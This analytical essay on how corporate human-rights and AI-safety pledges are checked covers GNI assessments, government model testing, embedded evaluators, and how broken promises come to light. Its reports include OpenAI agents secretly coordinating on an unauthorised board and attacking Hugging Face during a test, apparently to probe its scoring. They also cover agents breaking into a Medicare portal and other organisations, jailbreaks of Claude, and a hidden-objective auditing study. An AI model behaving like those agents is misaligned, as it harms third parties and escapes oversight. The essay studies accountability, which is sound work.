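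King and Lenox could test Responsible Care in a similar way because chemical plants had to report their emissions. For AI developers, the easiest thing to check is the delay between a model's release and its safety report, because anyone can record both dates. Access to model weights is much harder to check, since only someone inside the company can see who has it. Defenders should expect companies with better scores to do better on both kinds of check, while pessimists should expect an advantage mainly on the checks that outsiders can make.

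## What confidential assessments can and cannot establish

A company that lets an outsider read its files and question its staff can show that person far more than it would publish. It usually requires most of this to stay confidential, so the public gets a verdict but little of the evidence for it. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) has run assessments on these terms since 2013, and several AI developers now give outsiders access on terms they set themselves.

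### Inside a GNI assessment

Global Network Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024) sets out the current procedure:

1. The company picks an assessor from a pool of organisations that GNI has accredited and trained. The two negotiate the fee, which the company pays.
2. The assessor reads internal documents and checks the company's answers to a standard set of questions, such as when staff must refer a government demand to senior managers. The company may write the first draft of most answers itself.
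3. The assessor interviews the people who handle these matters.
4. The assessor and the company agree on about eight cases to examine closely, including some government demands. GNI's non-company members suggest cases, and the assessor must explain why any of their suggestions were left out.
5. The assessor completes a confidential report with recommendations. Before GNI sees it, the company has two chances to correct errors and remove confidential information.
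6. A group of GNI members questions the company and the assessor, then makes a provisional decision. GNI's board makes the final one.
7. GNI publishes a summary, from which the company can exclude anything that wasn't already public. The company publishes its own account within six months.

Suppose police ask an email company for a journalist's messages and the company hands over some of them. If this becomes one of the eight cases, the assessor can read the demand, ask the lawyer who handled it how she interpreted it, and check whether she tried to narrow it. GNI's members read an account of what she did and can ask the company about it. The public might get an anonymous sentence about a company that narrowed a demand, or nothing.

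According to the Global Network Initiative's *Assessment FAQ*, the people who carry out an assessment can't take a job with the company or do other GNI-related work for it for the next 12 months, a rule meant to keep them independent. But assessors still compete for the companies' business. In the fourth cycle the companies chose only six of the 11 accredited assessors, and an assessor might reasonably worry that a reputation for harshness would leave it without work.

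The assessor doesn't decide whether the company passes, which reduces this problem. The provisional decision needs a supermajority, and the company under assessment can't vote on it. However, other companies can, and they will be assessed too. If an assessment finds a compliance problem, the company must draw up a plan to fix it. The board can also put a company under special review for at least 120 days, and can end its membership if it still fails to comply.

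### A verdict on effort

The board decides whether a company has made a "good faith effort" to put GNI's principles into practice and has improved over time, which is different from deciding whether the company protected its users. Suppose two companies each receive 1,000 improper demands in a year. The first has written procedures, trained lawyers and a new system for reviewing difficult cases, but it loses most of its arguments with officials and hands over data 600 times. The second has no written procedures and keeps poor records, but its stubborn chief lawyer refuses all but 100 demands. The first company would pass much more easily, even though it protected far fewer people.

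The Global Network Initiative's public report on its fourth assessment cycle, *The GNI Principles at Work* (2023), states that the case studies aren't statistically representative and that the assessment doesn't judge how a company handled any individual case. It defends the good-faith standard by arguing that technology and law change constantly, so a definitive rating would soon be out of date. Judging effort is also arguably fairer, because a company can do everything right and still lose in court.

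A company can satisfy some of the standard questions with a written policy alone. One is a yes-or-no question about whether the company has policies to ensure that it challenges improper demands in domestic courts in appropriate circumstances. A company that has such a policy but has never used it can truthfully answer yes. The case studies are supposed to show what happens in practice, but eight cases are very few for a company that receives thousands of requests a year. GNI concedes in its FAQ that it can't determine whether such a company acts appropriately every time.

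If a company mishandles 5% of the demands it receives, eight cases picked at random have only a 34% chance of including at least one mishandled one (1 − 0.95⁸). If it mishandles 20%, the chance is 83%. GNI's selection probably finds mishandled cases more often than random selection would, because civil-society groups, academics and investors can direct the assessor to likely problems. In the fourth cycle, 68 of the 88 cases reflected their suggestions. But the company has to agree to the final list, and one badly handled case wouldn't necessarily change the verdict.

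### Thirty decisions and no failures

No company failed in any of GNI's four completed cycles.

| Cycle | Results published | Companies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013/14 | January 2014 | 3 | All found to be making good-faith efforts |
| 2015/16 | July 2016 | 5 | All found to be making good-faith efforts |
| 2018/19 | April 2020 | 11 | All found to be making good-faith efforts |
| 2021/22 | October 2023 | 11, with 114 interviews and 88 cases | All found to be making good-faith efforts |
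| Fifth cycle | November 2026, for the 2025 assessments | 6 so far | Progress reported and improvements recommended |

The first cycle covered Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, all found compliant in Global Network Initiative's *GNI Report Finds Google, Microsoft, and Yahoo Compliant with Free Expression* (2014). Facebook and LinkedIn joined them in the second cycle, when Global Network Initiative (2016) again called the companies compliant but explained that the word meant they were making good-faith efforts. A casual reader could easily take it to mean much more. The third cycle added seven telecommunications companies (Global Network Initiative, *2018/2019 Company Assessments*). Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023) announced the fourth set of favourable decisions, each with recommendations.

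That makes 30 decisions about 14 companies, counting Yahoo and Verizon Media as one. Millicom and Telefónica took part in the third cycle but not the fourth. Neither necessarily expected to fail, but a system will tend to have a better record if its members can leave.

The latest results cover Google, Meta, Verizon, the African telecommunications company MTN, the Wikimedia Foundation and Zoom. *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (Anjum, 2026) describes some of the recommendations, which are more informative than the verdicts. GNI advised Zoom to set up a dedicated human-rights function under a senior manager, MTN to simplify its human-rights playbook for non-expert regional staff, and Wikimedia to write down standard procedures for responding to government demands. Anjum also praises the companies' progress, so probably none of the six failed.

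These results took a long time to arrive. In January 2025, GNI's assessment manager expected every company in the cycle to be assessed by the end of that year (Aung, 2025, *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment*). GNI left several for 2026, including Microsoft and Nokia, and their results are due in 2027 (Anjum, 2026, *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report*). Under GNI's schedule, the main period under review for returning members such as Google began in April or October 2022. The public therefore waited about four years to learn how those companies had behaved at its start, and a frontier AI developer might release a dozen models in that time.

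According to Human Rights Watch (2014), the first round of assessments still provided evidence that companies can and do build voluntary standards on privacy and free expression into their operations. An assessor who has read the procedures and met the people who use them provides much better evidence of this than a company's website does.

### How much a pass tells the public

A pass on a confidential assessment is informative only if companies that break their promises often fail. We can use Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, to calculate how much this failure rate affects the probability that a company that passed has kept its promises.

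Take 100 companies, of which 60 comply with their pledge and 40 do not. All these numbers are invented. Suppose that every compliant company passes its assessment, and so do 95% of the others. Then 60 compliant and 38 non-compliant companies pass, and the chance that a company with a pass is compliant is:

60 ÷ (60 + 38) ≈ 61%

Before the assessment, the chance was 60%. The assessor may have spent six months in the company's offices, but the public has learned almost nothing from the verdict. If only 30% of non-compliant companies pass, 12 of them get through, and the result is quite different:

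60 ÷ (60 + 12) ≈ 83%

GNI's record doesn't show which kind of test it runs. If 60% of its companies complied, each assessment would have a 72% chance of ending in a pass under the stricter test, and the chance of 30 passes in a row would be less than one in 10,000. Under the lenient test, each assessment would have a 98% chance of a pass, and the chance of 30 in a row would be about 55%. So the record is hard to reconcile with a strict test applied to companies of mixed quality.

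But 30 passes in a row fit just as well with a strict test of very good companies. If 98% of companies complied, even the strict test would produce that result about two-thirds of the time. These calculations treat the 30 decisions as independent, which they probably aren't fully, since Google and Microsoft account for eight of them. GNI's defenders could fairly say that only companies that take human rights seriously join, critics could reply that almost any company willing to hire a human-rights lawyer can show good faith, and both may well be right.

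GNI could make its results more useful without failing any company. In each later assessment, the assessor has to report whether the company carried out the earlier recommendations. If GNI published these findings, outsiders could distinguish a company that carried out nine of its ten recommendations from one that carried out only three, even if both had passed.

### What secrecy hides and what it buys

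The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) left GNI in October 2013 because it no longer believed that assessments could find the most serious problems. Earlier that year, Edward Snowden's leaks had revealed how the US National Security Agency collected data from internet companies and weakened security products. American law stopped companies from discussing much of this, even with other members of GNI. EFF wrote that it could no longer sign joint statements without knowing what compromises the companies might have been forced to make. It doubted that audits, "no matter how independent", would uncover what governments did in secret.

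This objection holds even if the company is honest and the assessor is willing to criticize it. The company's lawyers still can't mention an order that the law forbids them to reveal. Examining more cases wouldn't help, because the secret order would never be among them. GNI requires assessors to state whether they had enough information, but an assessor can't report that a document is missing if she doesn't know it exists.

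Secrecy can hide good conduct too. In 2007 and 2008 Yahoo fought an American surveillance demand in a secret court, and it complied only after losing and facing a fine of $250,000 a day. Until the court papers became public in 2014, an assessor who did not know about the case could not have credited Yahoo for what was probably its most determined defence of its users.

EFF's argument is weaker for ordinary police requests and orders to remove posts, which companies can often discuss. Companies may still withhold information about these to protect trade secrets, users' privacy or legal advice. Global Network Initiative admits in its *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) that claims of attorney-client privilege limited what the assessors could see. Since lawyers usually handle government demands, the privilege could cover some of the most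 important evidence.

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) defends confidentiality on the grounds that companies would otherwise say much less. In its report on the fourth cycle, GNI argues that secrecy lets companies ask for advice and lets civil-society members learn how the companies really work. GNI's *Assessment Reports* adds that GNI combines cases, and anonymises some, so that companies can keep resisting overbroad demands. Police who learned that a company rejects every request without a judge's signature, for example, might start forging signatures. Publishing a case could also endanger the company's staff in the country concerned.

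These are good reasons to keep case details secret, but weaker reasons to hide how the board voted. If five of the 22 board members in the fourth cycle had voted against a company, publishing that number wouldn't have helped any police force, and readers would have learned much more from it than from an announcement that sounded unanimous. The best counterargument is that board members might become more diplomatic if they knew GNI would publish the count, though it could do so without saying who voted which way.

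### Government tests before release

*Adapting GNI's Assessment Process to Meet Evolving Expectations* (Aung, 2024) explains that GNI promised its assessors guidance for the fifth cycle on reviewing how members check the human-rights risks of their AI features. But these reviews cover free expression and privacy. Whether a model could help someone build a weapon is a question for different specialists. Unlike GNI's assessors, who can't recreate a police demand from three years ago, these specialists can test the model directly, and another team can repeat the test.

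Governments employ some of these specialists. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some frontier models before release. In August 2024 the American institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models for testing. That autumn the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers tried publicly known methods of getting around the model's safeguards, and most worked.

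Taxpayers pay for these tests, so the testers don't have to worry about losing a client. They can also publish unwelcome results, as they did in this case, though they have good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker. Their weakness is that, under a voluntary agreement, the developer decides whether to hand over the model, how early, and in which version. An institute that embarrasses a developer too often may get the next model later, or not at all.

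The institutes published their findings on Claude about four weeks after Anthropic released the model, and called them preliminary because their time had been limited. They reported what the model could do and how well its safeguards held up, but did not determine whether Anthropic had kept its promises. To do that, they would have needed to see how Anthropic's executives interpreted the results and why those executives released the model.

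### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 are better placed to answer that question because they work inside the companies for months. The table compares the terms of the two best-documented arrangements with those of GNI and the government institutes.

| Evaluator | Who chooses it | What it can see | What it can publish |
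|---|---|---|---|
| GNI assessor | The company, from GNI's pool | Documents and staff, except what the company withholds | Nothing itself; GNI publishes a summary |
| Government institute | The government, but the developer decides on access | Mainly the model | Its findings, usually without sensitive details |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | About as much as Anthropic's own risk teams, with some exceptions | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can dispute in public |
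| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | What it needs to study covert behaviour by models, but only staff whom OpenAI selects | Its findings, but it needs confirmation of what staff tell it |

The right to complain in public is the biggest improvement on GNI. When a GNI company withholds something important, the assessor tells GNI, but the public may never find out. METR and Apollo can both say publicly that something is missing. In terms of the Bayes example, this should reduce the share of badly behaved companies that receive a clean report, because a company can't hide a problem without drawing attention to the gap.

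A confidential assessment works only for problems that the evaluator knows about. To keep a problem from METR, Anthropic would have to keep it from its own risk teams, which is possible but awkward, and somebody would probably notice. At OpenAI, an inconvenient fact could remain hidden in the internal chat, which no assessor can read, without anybody having to lie.

METR has less of a financial conflict of interest than a GNI assessor. It said in 2025 that it took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but accepted free model access and computing credits. It still needs the companies' cooperation, because it can hardly study frontier models without it. Accenture has far more to lose, because a critical report could endanger its billion-dollar partnership with Anthropic. The White House Accord calls for an external auditor but lets the company choose the auditor, so it does nothing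 to prevent such a conflict.

The evaluators' instructions may matter even more than their access. An evaluator asked whether a developer takes safety seriously would probably answer yes, much as GNI's board always has, because almost any large AI company could point to a dedicated team, a long framework and a list of recent improvements. It would be better to ask whether the developer released any model before completing the tests that its framework required. The answer could differ between developers, and a yes would be hard to explain away.

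### The reviews of the Hugging Face incident

The outside reviews of OpenAI's most serious known incident show what assessors can establish when they have this kind of question. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, somebody broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI published a report on 26 August, as did METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits.

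METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test's scoring system worked, and that stealing the answers was less important.

These are specific claims about what happened that could turn out to be wrong. Hugging Face presumably has its own records of the break-in, so it could contradict a reviewer who played down the attack. A GNI assessor rarely faces this risk, because a journalist whose emails went to the police often doesn't know this and will never see the assessment.

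In other ways the reviewers depended on OpenAI as a GNI assessor depends on the company it assesses. They could hardly have studied the agents' messages and reasoning without OpenAI's cooperation, so OpenAI effectively decided who could investigate. If METR followed its payment policy, OpenAI didn't pay for the review. The findings were embarrassing enough to suggest that OpenAI didn't control what METR wrote.

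The incident was also unusual because it was already public knowledge. OpenAI had little to gain from keeping the reviewers out, since refusing would have looked like an attempt to hide something worse. A developer does not face that pressure when nobody has noticed an incident. Good reviews of a well-known failure are therefore little help in estimating how many smaller ones remain unknown.

### Measuring what assessors miss

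The most important number in the Bayes example was the share of non-compliant companies that pass anyway. Nobody knows this share for GNI or for any of the AI arrangements, but researchers have measured something similar for tests of models. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three identified the objective. The fourth team could only use the model as an ordinary customer would, and did not identify it.

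Four teams and one model are a very small sample, but the method could work for companies as well as models. With a developer's permission, a third party could plant false records in the developer's files, such as a log showing that staff skipped a required safety test or that someone copied model weights without approval. The embedded evaluators would know that such records might exist, but not where or how many. If they found 14 of 20, their miss rate would be 30%, the same as that of the stricter test in the example. A clean report from them would be very weak evidence that the developer had complied if they found only one.

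The developer would need to make sure no planted record misled its own engineers about a real danger. The exercise would also somewhat overstate the evaluators' ability to find breaches, because nobody would be trying to hide the planted ones. Executives who had actually broken a promise might choose their words carefully, hold important conversations in person, and steer the evaluators towards other work.

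## Who discovers broken promises

When a technology company breaks a promise, the public usually hears about it from a journalist, an outside researcher or a former employee. No confidential assessment revealed any of the cases below. AI developers found some of the 2026 incidents themselves, mainly because nobody else could see what their agents had been doing.

| Case | First to notice | Evidence |
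|---|---|---|
| Israeli surveillance data on Microsoft's cloud (2025) | Journalists | Leaked documents and inside sources |
| Chinese political censorship in Bing's North American search suggestions (2022) | University researchers | Tests of the public product |
| OpenAI's agreements silencing former staff (2024) | Former employees and a journalist | The agreements |
| xAI's missed deadline for a safety framework (2025) | A group that tracks pledges | xAI's own publications |
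| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face (2026) | Hugging Face, the victim | Its own systems |
| OpenAI agent's break-in at an Australian Medicare portal (2026) | OpenAI, about eight weeks later | Records of its agents' runs |
| Anthropic models' break-ins at three organisations (2026) | Anthropic, apparently | Records of its own tests |

This list probably overstates the share of breaches that outsiders find, because those that a company catches early and fixes quietly leave no public record. But the companies had either missed or kept quiet about the breaches that outsiders did find, so these would otherwise have stayed hidden.

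### Microsoft's cloud and Unit 8200

Microsoft has promised to follow the UN Guiding Principles, and its terms of service forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. By May 2025, employees and journalists were asking whether the Israeli military had used that technology to harm people in Gaza. In a first review, Microsoft's staff and an unnamed outside firm interviewed dozens of employees and read internal documents. They found no evidence that anyone had used its AI or its cloud platform, Azure, to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms of service (Microsoft, 2025). But Microsoft warned that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers. The Associated Press reported that Microsoft had also acknowledged selling advanced AI and cloud services to the Israeli military during the war (Biesecker, Burke and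 Mednick, 2025).

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian published a joint investigation with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, based on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Unit 8200, the Israeli military's main eavesdropping unit, had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls to a separate area of Azure. The unit's own servers had room only for the calls of tens of thousands of suspects.

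The Guardian concluded from the documents that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters couldn't tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources told them the military had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza, and several sources insisted the project had saved Israeli lives. Microsoft replied that it had never known about any surveillance of civilians.

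Nine days later, Microsoft announced that the law firm Covington & Burling would investigate. On 25 September, Microsoft's president told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the evidence so far supported elements of the Guardian's reporting, including the defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including specific cloud storage and AI services used by one unit. *Israel/OPT* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reports that Microsoft told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated the company's terms of service.

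Microsoft has never listed exactly what it switched off, as EFF complained in May 2026. Access Now's *Microsoft come clean about your ties to the Israeli military* adds that Microsoft hasn't disclosed which services remain active. The defence ministry kept many of its other contracts, including licences for Windows and Office, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud. So the unit lost its supplier because of the reporting, but the surveillance probably didn't end.

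### Why the second review found more than the first

Smith thanked the Guardian for drawing on sources who had "information we could not access". IPJC (2026), a Catholic justice group, cited this in a shareholder proposal as a sign that Microsoft's human rights due diligence had failed. Microsoft can reasonably reply that it had also promised not to look at its customers' data. A cloud company that opened every customer's files to check for abuse would seriously threaten privacy.

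But this doesn't fully explain the first review, because the second didn't open the ministry's files either. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which closed the inquiry in June 2026, confirms that the investigators used only Microsoft's own business data. Records of how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands presumably already existed during the first review. The journalists told Microsoft which unit, what kind of data and which country to look at, whereas the first team had started with a much broader question about harm in Gaza.

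Microsoft's headquarters may also have known less than its local office. In May 2026 the head of Microsoft Israel left after an investigation by global management, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. According to The Decoder's summary of Globes' reporting, the company wanted to know whether the office had been open enough with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. A review that relies on interviews is unlikely to discover a broken promise if the people interviewed don't want to disclose it.

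GNI's assessments didn't catch the problem, and Microsoft had passed all four rounds. The unit began storing calls on Azure in about 2022, and the results of Microsoft's next assessment aren't due until 2027. GNI's assessors might have missed it anyway, because they mostly look at government demands, and here the government was a customer paying to store its own data.

### A test that needed no leak

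Sometimes an outsider can find a breach just by using the product. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, did this with the search suggestions that Microsoft's Bing shows as a user types. For *Bada Bing, Bada Boom* (2022), its researchers took 97,698 names in English letters and 7,186 in Chinese characters from popular Wikipedia articles. They entered each name in three ways and treated it as censored if Bing never suggested it even though Bing's search data showed a minimum level of interest in it over the previous six months.

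For American users searching in English, most of the censored names were connected with pornography or other erotic content, but 11 were politically sensitive in China. They included Xi Jinping, the Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo, and "Tank Man", the protester photographed in front of tanks near Tiananmen Square. The researchers also tried all 366 dates in the year. Under the American settings, Bing gave suggestions for every date except "June fourth", the date of the Tiananmen Square killings.

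Citizen Lab could rule out chance, but not a mistake by Microsoft. The filter was crude enough to hide Dick Cheney's name, apparently because of his first name. Thubron, in *Report says Microsoft is censoring politically sensitive Chinese names*, notes that Microsoft blamed human error, as it had in 2021 when Bing hid images of Tank Man from American users. The tests proved that Americans were getting Chinese political censorship, which is hard to reconcile with a pledge to protect free expression, but only someone who read Microsoft's internal records could have learned whether anyone there had chosen this.

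### Groups that track AI pledges

Several small groups check AI developers against their promises, mostly by reading what the developers publish. METR tests models, and it also compares companies' frontier safety frameworks and lists the elements they share. AI Lab Watch, largely the work of one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, scored developers on their safety practices. In 2025 he argued that the companies' published test results mostly didn't support their claims that their models were safe.

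The Midas Project, a nonprofit founded by Tyler Johnston, tracks how companies carry out the Seoul commitments and records changes to their policies, including unannounced ones. In February 2025 Elon Musk's xAI published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project pointed out in May that the deadline had passed, and xAI published the new version in August. The group has since accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, a California law on frontier AI.

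Outsiders are best at discovering broken promises when the promise includes a date or names a document that anyone can look for, so they miss most of what happens inside a company.

### The silence of OpenAI's former employees

Employees know much more than trackers, but until 2024 many who left OpenAI couldn't say what they knew. In May of that year Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company for life and from mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose vested equity, shares in the company's profits that they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and expected to give up equity worth about $1.7 million.

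Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to equity, and that OpenAI had never taken any back. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. Within days, OpenAI told most former employees that it wouldn't hold them to the agreements and dropped the clause from its exit papers.

The agreements bound the people most likely to know if OpenAI had broken a safety pledge, though the agreements didn't themselves break one. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team never got anywhere near that amount. No one outside the company could have measured this, so disclosure depended on insiders deciding that the public should know, as it had with the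 leak of Google's Dragonfly project.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind went further in an open letter. They asked AI companies to drop such agreements, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with regulators and outside experts, and not retaliate against staff who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks they worried about weren't yet illegal. This is a particular weakness of voluntary pledges, because an employee who reveals that her company broke one may have no legal protection.

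### Incidents that developers reported themselves

AI developers reported several serious incidents themselves in 2026. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly, some as early as April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. On 16 September OpenAI launched a framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour and released its first six reports.

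Defenders of voluntary pledges can reasonably count these disclosures as successes. A company that only wanted to avoid embarrassment might have kept quiet about a break-in that the victims hadn't traced to it. But the disclosures came after Hugging Face had revealed the July attack on its systems, when the public and the developers were watching for similar cases. It isn't clear that the companies would have searched as hard or published as much without that attention.

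The Medicare incident shows the limits of self-reporting. On 18 June an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and reached both public and non-public files. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 55 days after the breach, following a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September, 29 days later.

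The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and they took almost 36 hours to see it. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reported that Altman conceded that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch".

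OpenAI's first six public reports didn't include this case. Tom's Hardware explains that incidents affecting somebody else are disclosed more slowly, for security reasons. Some delay makes sense, because publishing a flaw before the victim has fixed it would help other attackers. But the victim may want a longer delay. The agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything unless both sides agreed, and the detailed timeline became public only in November, after a senator asked for the documents.

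Victims may also be better placed to expose AI incidents than human-rights violations, because a company with good security can see that someone has broken into its servers. But Services Australia's experience suggests that many organisations don't have good enough security to detect a break-in, and for three months only OpenAI had the information to prove what had happened.

### Why the watchdogs are easy to lose

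In the earlier example, a developer kept its promise only if the chance of getting caught was above 50%. Suppose four outside groups watch the developer, and each has an independent 20% chance of noticing a breach. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%, so the developer keeps its promise. If one group closes, the chance falls to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, and the developer breaks its promise. In reality the groups aren't independent. If they all rely on leaks from the same few employees, a lawsuit that scares those employees into silence could keep all four groups from noticing a breach.

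Funding can disappear quickly. In January 2025 the US government, a major funder of digital-rights work abroad, froze most foreign aid. In March it tried to terminate its grant to the Open Technology Fund, which received more than $40 million a year for tools and research to counter online censorship. The fund sued, and the government withdrew the termination within weeks. A small group that depends on a single grant might not survive that long or be able to afford lawyers.

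AI watchdogs depend more on private donors, who are often close to the industry. METR received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which pools money from philanthropists. The Future of Life Institute got most of its wealth from cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin donated in 2021, which it sold for about $665 million. One of its co-founders, Jaan Tallinn, also led the first large funding round for Anthropic, which has the top grade in the institute's index. This connection doesn't show that the institute favours Anthropic, but critics would rightly object if a car-safety group had the same connection to a carmaker.

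Answering a company's lawyers can also make it hard for a group with a handful of staff to keep watching that company, whatever the company intends. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including the Midas Project, and asked about their funding. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. Johnston denied any connection with Musk and said the subpoena made it practically impossible for the Midas Project to get insurance.

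Employees risk more. Microsoft fired five people in connection with protests over its work for Israel, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud*. Some protesters had disrupted company events, which many employers would punish, so the firings don't prove that Microsoft would fire someone for reporting a concern. But they may still make employees afraid to contact a journalist.

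Companies can also ignore questions. EFF asked Google and Amazon how they were fulfilling their human-rights promises, and received no substantive answer from either. Without an answer, a watchdog needs its own evidence, and getting it can require unusual skill and luck. Citizen Lab's *From Protest to Peril* (2026) reports that Jordanian activists' phones carried traces of phone-extraction tools made by the Israeli company Cellebrite. The researchers could examine the phones because the authorities had returned them. Cellebrite didn't deny the findings. It told reporters that it vets customers against human-rights criteria, according to The Record.

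Checking an AI model is even harder. In 2025, Princeton-led researchers spent about $40,000 running nine models through nine tests of how well they act as agents. A watchdog would have to pay again for each major release, and testing whether a model helps with biological weapons requires specialists whom developers also want to hire. An outsider with an ordinary account sees only the public version of the model, and the developer may suspend the account if the outsider asks for dangerous information. The Medicare agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards, so testing the public version would not have revealed what it could do.

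### What would make detection less a matter of luck

A deadline for telling victims would be the simplest improvement. European law gives companies 72 hours to notify the regulator after they discover a breach of personal data. If OpenAI had notified Services Australia within 72 hours of its discovery, the agency would have known by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. A deadline wouldn't have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI noticed. To shorten that delay, developers would have to monitor their agents' activity outside the test environment as it happens.

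Employees also need someone to whom they can report broken promises. Microsoft now lets staff report concerns about its technology anonymously, but the reports go to another team at Microsoft. An evaluator who works inside the company and is allowed to publish what she learns would be a better recipient. METR's staff at Anthropic could receive such reports if employees are allowed to speak to them without a manager present. Apollo would find this harder because OpenAI restricts publishing what employees say.

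Companies could also look for problems in records they already have. Microsoft is reviewing what should trigger extra human-rights checks. An obvious trigger would be a sudden increase in how much a military customer stores in a foreign country, which Microsoft could detect without access to the customer's files. AI developers could similarly alert an outside evaluator whenever an agent contacts a system that its task didn't require.

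Watchdogs would be safer with several years of funding from a pool that no single donor or company controls. The pool needn't be large by the industry's standards. One per cent of the $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest in its partnership with Accenture would be $10 million, more than half of METR's 2024 grant. Developers could contribute without choosing the recipients, and could promise not to ban or sue researchers who test their models in good faith. Keeping that promise would be a small burden, and outsiders would find out quickly if a developer broke it.

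Laws can also give a company's customers reason to worry. In 2022, Israel's justice ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, according to +972 Magazine. Unit 8200 carried on with the project, and Microsoft did not switch off any services until three years after the warning.

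## What happens when a government demands otherwise

Journalists and campaigners can embarrass a company that breaks its promise, but a government that wants the promise broken can do much more damage because it controls licences, networks, police and a great deal of spending. Companies wrote their free-expression and privacy pledges with this pressure in mind, and cases from China, Vietnam, Russia and Myanmar show how well the pledges withstood it. AI developers now face similar pressure from the US government, and this pressure is harder to escape because that government is their own.

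### Why companies usually give in

Suppose a country is worth $1 billion to a social network, and its government threatens to block the network unless it hides posts by dissidents. If the company sees a 30% chance that the government will carry out the threat, refusing has an expected cost of $300 million. If hiding the posts would cost the company $50 million in lost trust elsewhere, a company that considers only its own money, and not the dissidents' losses, will hide them. It will refuse only if it puts the chance of a block below 5%.

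A company can often give in to a government's demand without breaking its pledge, because company policies tend to follow the UN Guiding Principles in putting local law first when it conflicts with human rights. In its 2020 human-rights policy, Apple promises to follow the higher standard where national law and human-rights standards differ, but to respect national law where the two conflict. A government that wants Apple to comply therefore needs a law that conflicts with human rights, which authoritarian governments can easily pass.

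### Google in China

Google opened a censored Chinese search engine, Google.cn, in January 2006. It argued that filtered results were better for Chinese users than a foreign site that the authorities often blocked or slowed down. It told users when it had removed results and kept Gmail and its blogging service off Chinese servers to avoid a repeat of the Shi Tao case.

On 12 January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had attacked its systems, partly to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human-rights activists, and that it would stop censoring its search results in China. The Chinese government insisted that search engines follow its censorship rules. On 22 March Google began sending mainland users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong. Google had about a third of the Chinese search market at the time and lost nearly all of it. By 2014 China was blocking almost all of Google's services,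 while Baidu, its largest Chinese competitor, continued to censor.

Google had belonged to the Global Network Initiative (GNI) for 15 months when it made the announcement, and it had accepted censorship in China throughout that time. The pledge may have strengthened the case for leaving China, but the hacking was a more immediate reason.

Google later considered returning to China. In August 2018 the Intercept revealed Dragonfly, a project begun in spring 2017 to build a Chinese search app that would block forbidden websites and search terms. A prototype linked searches to users' phone numbers. Only a few hundred of Google's roughly 88,000 employees had known about it. About 1,400 employees signed a letter demanding more say over the ethics of their work, and some resigned.

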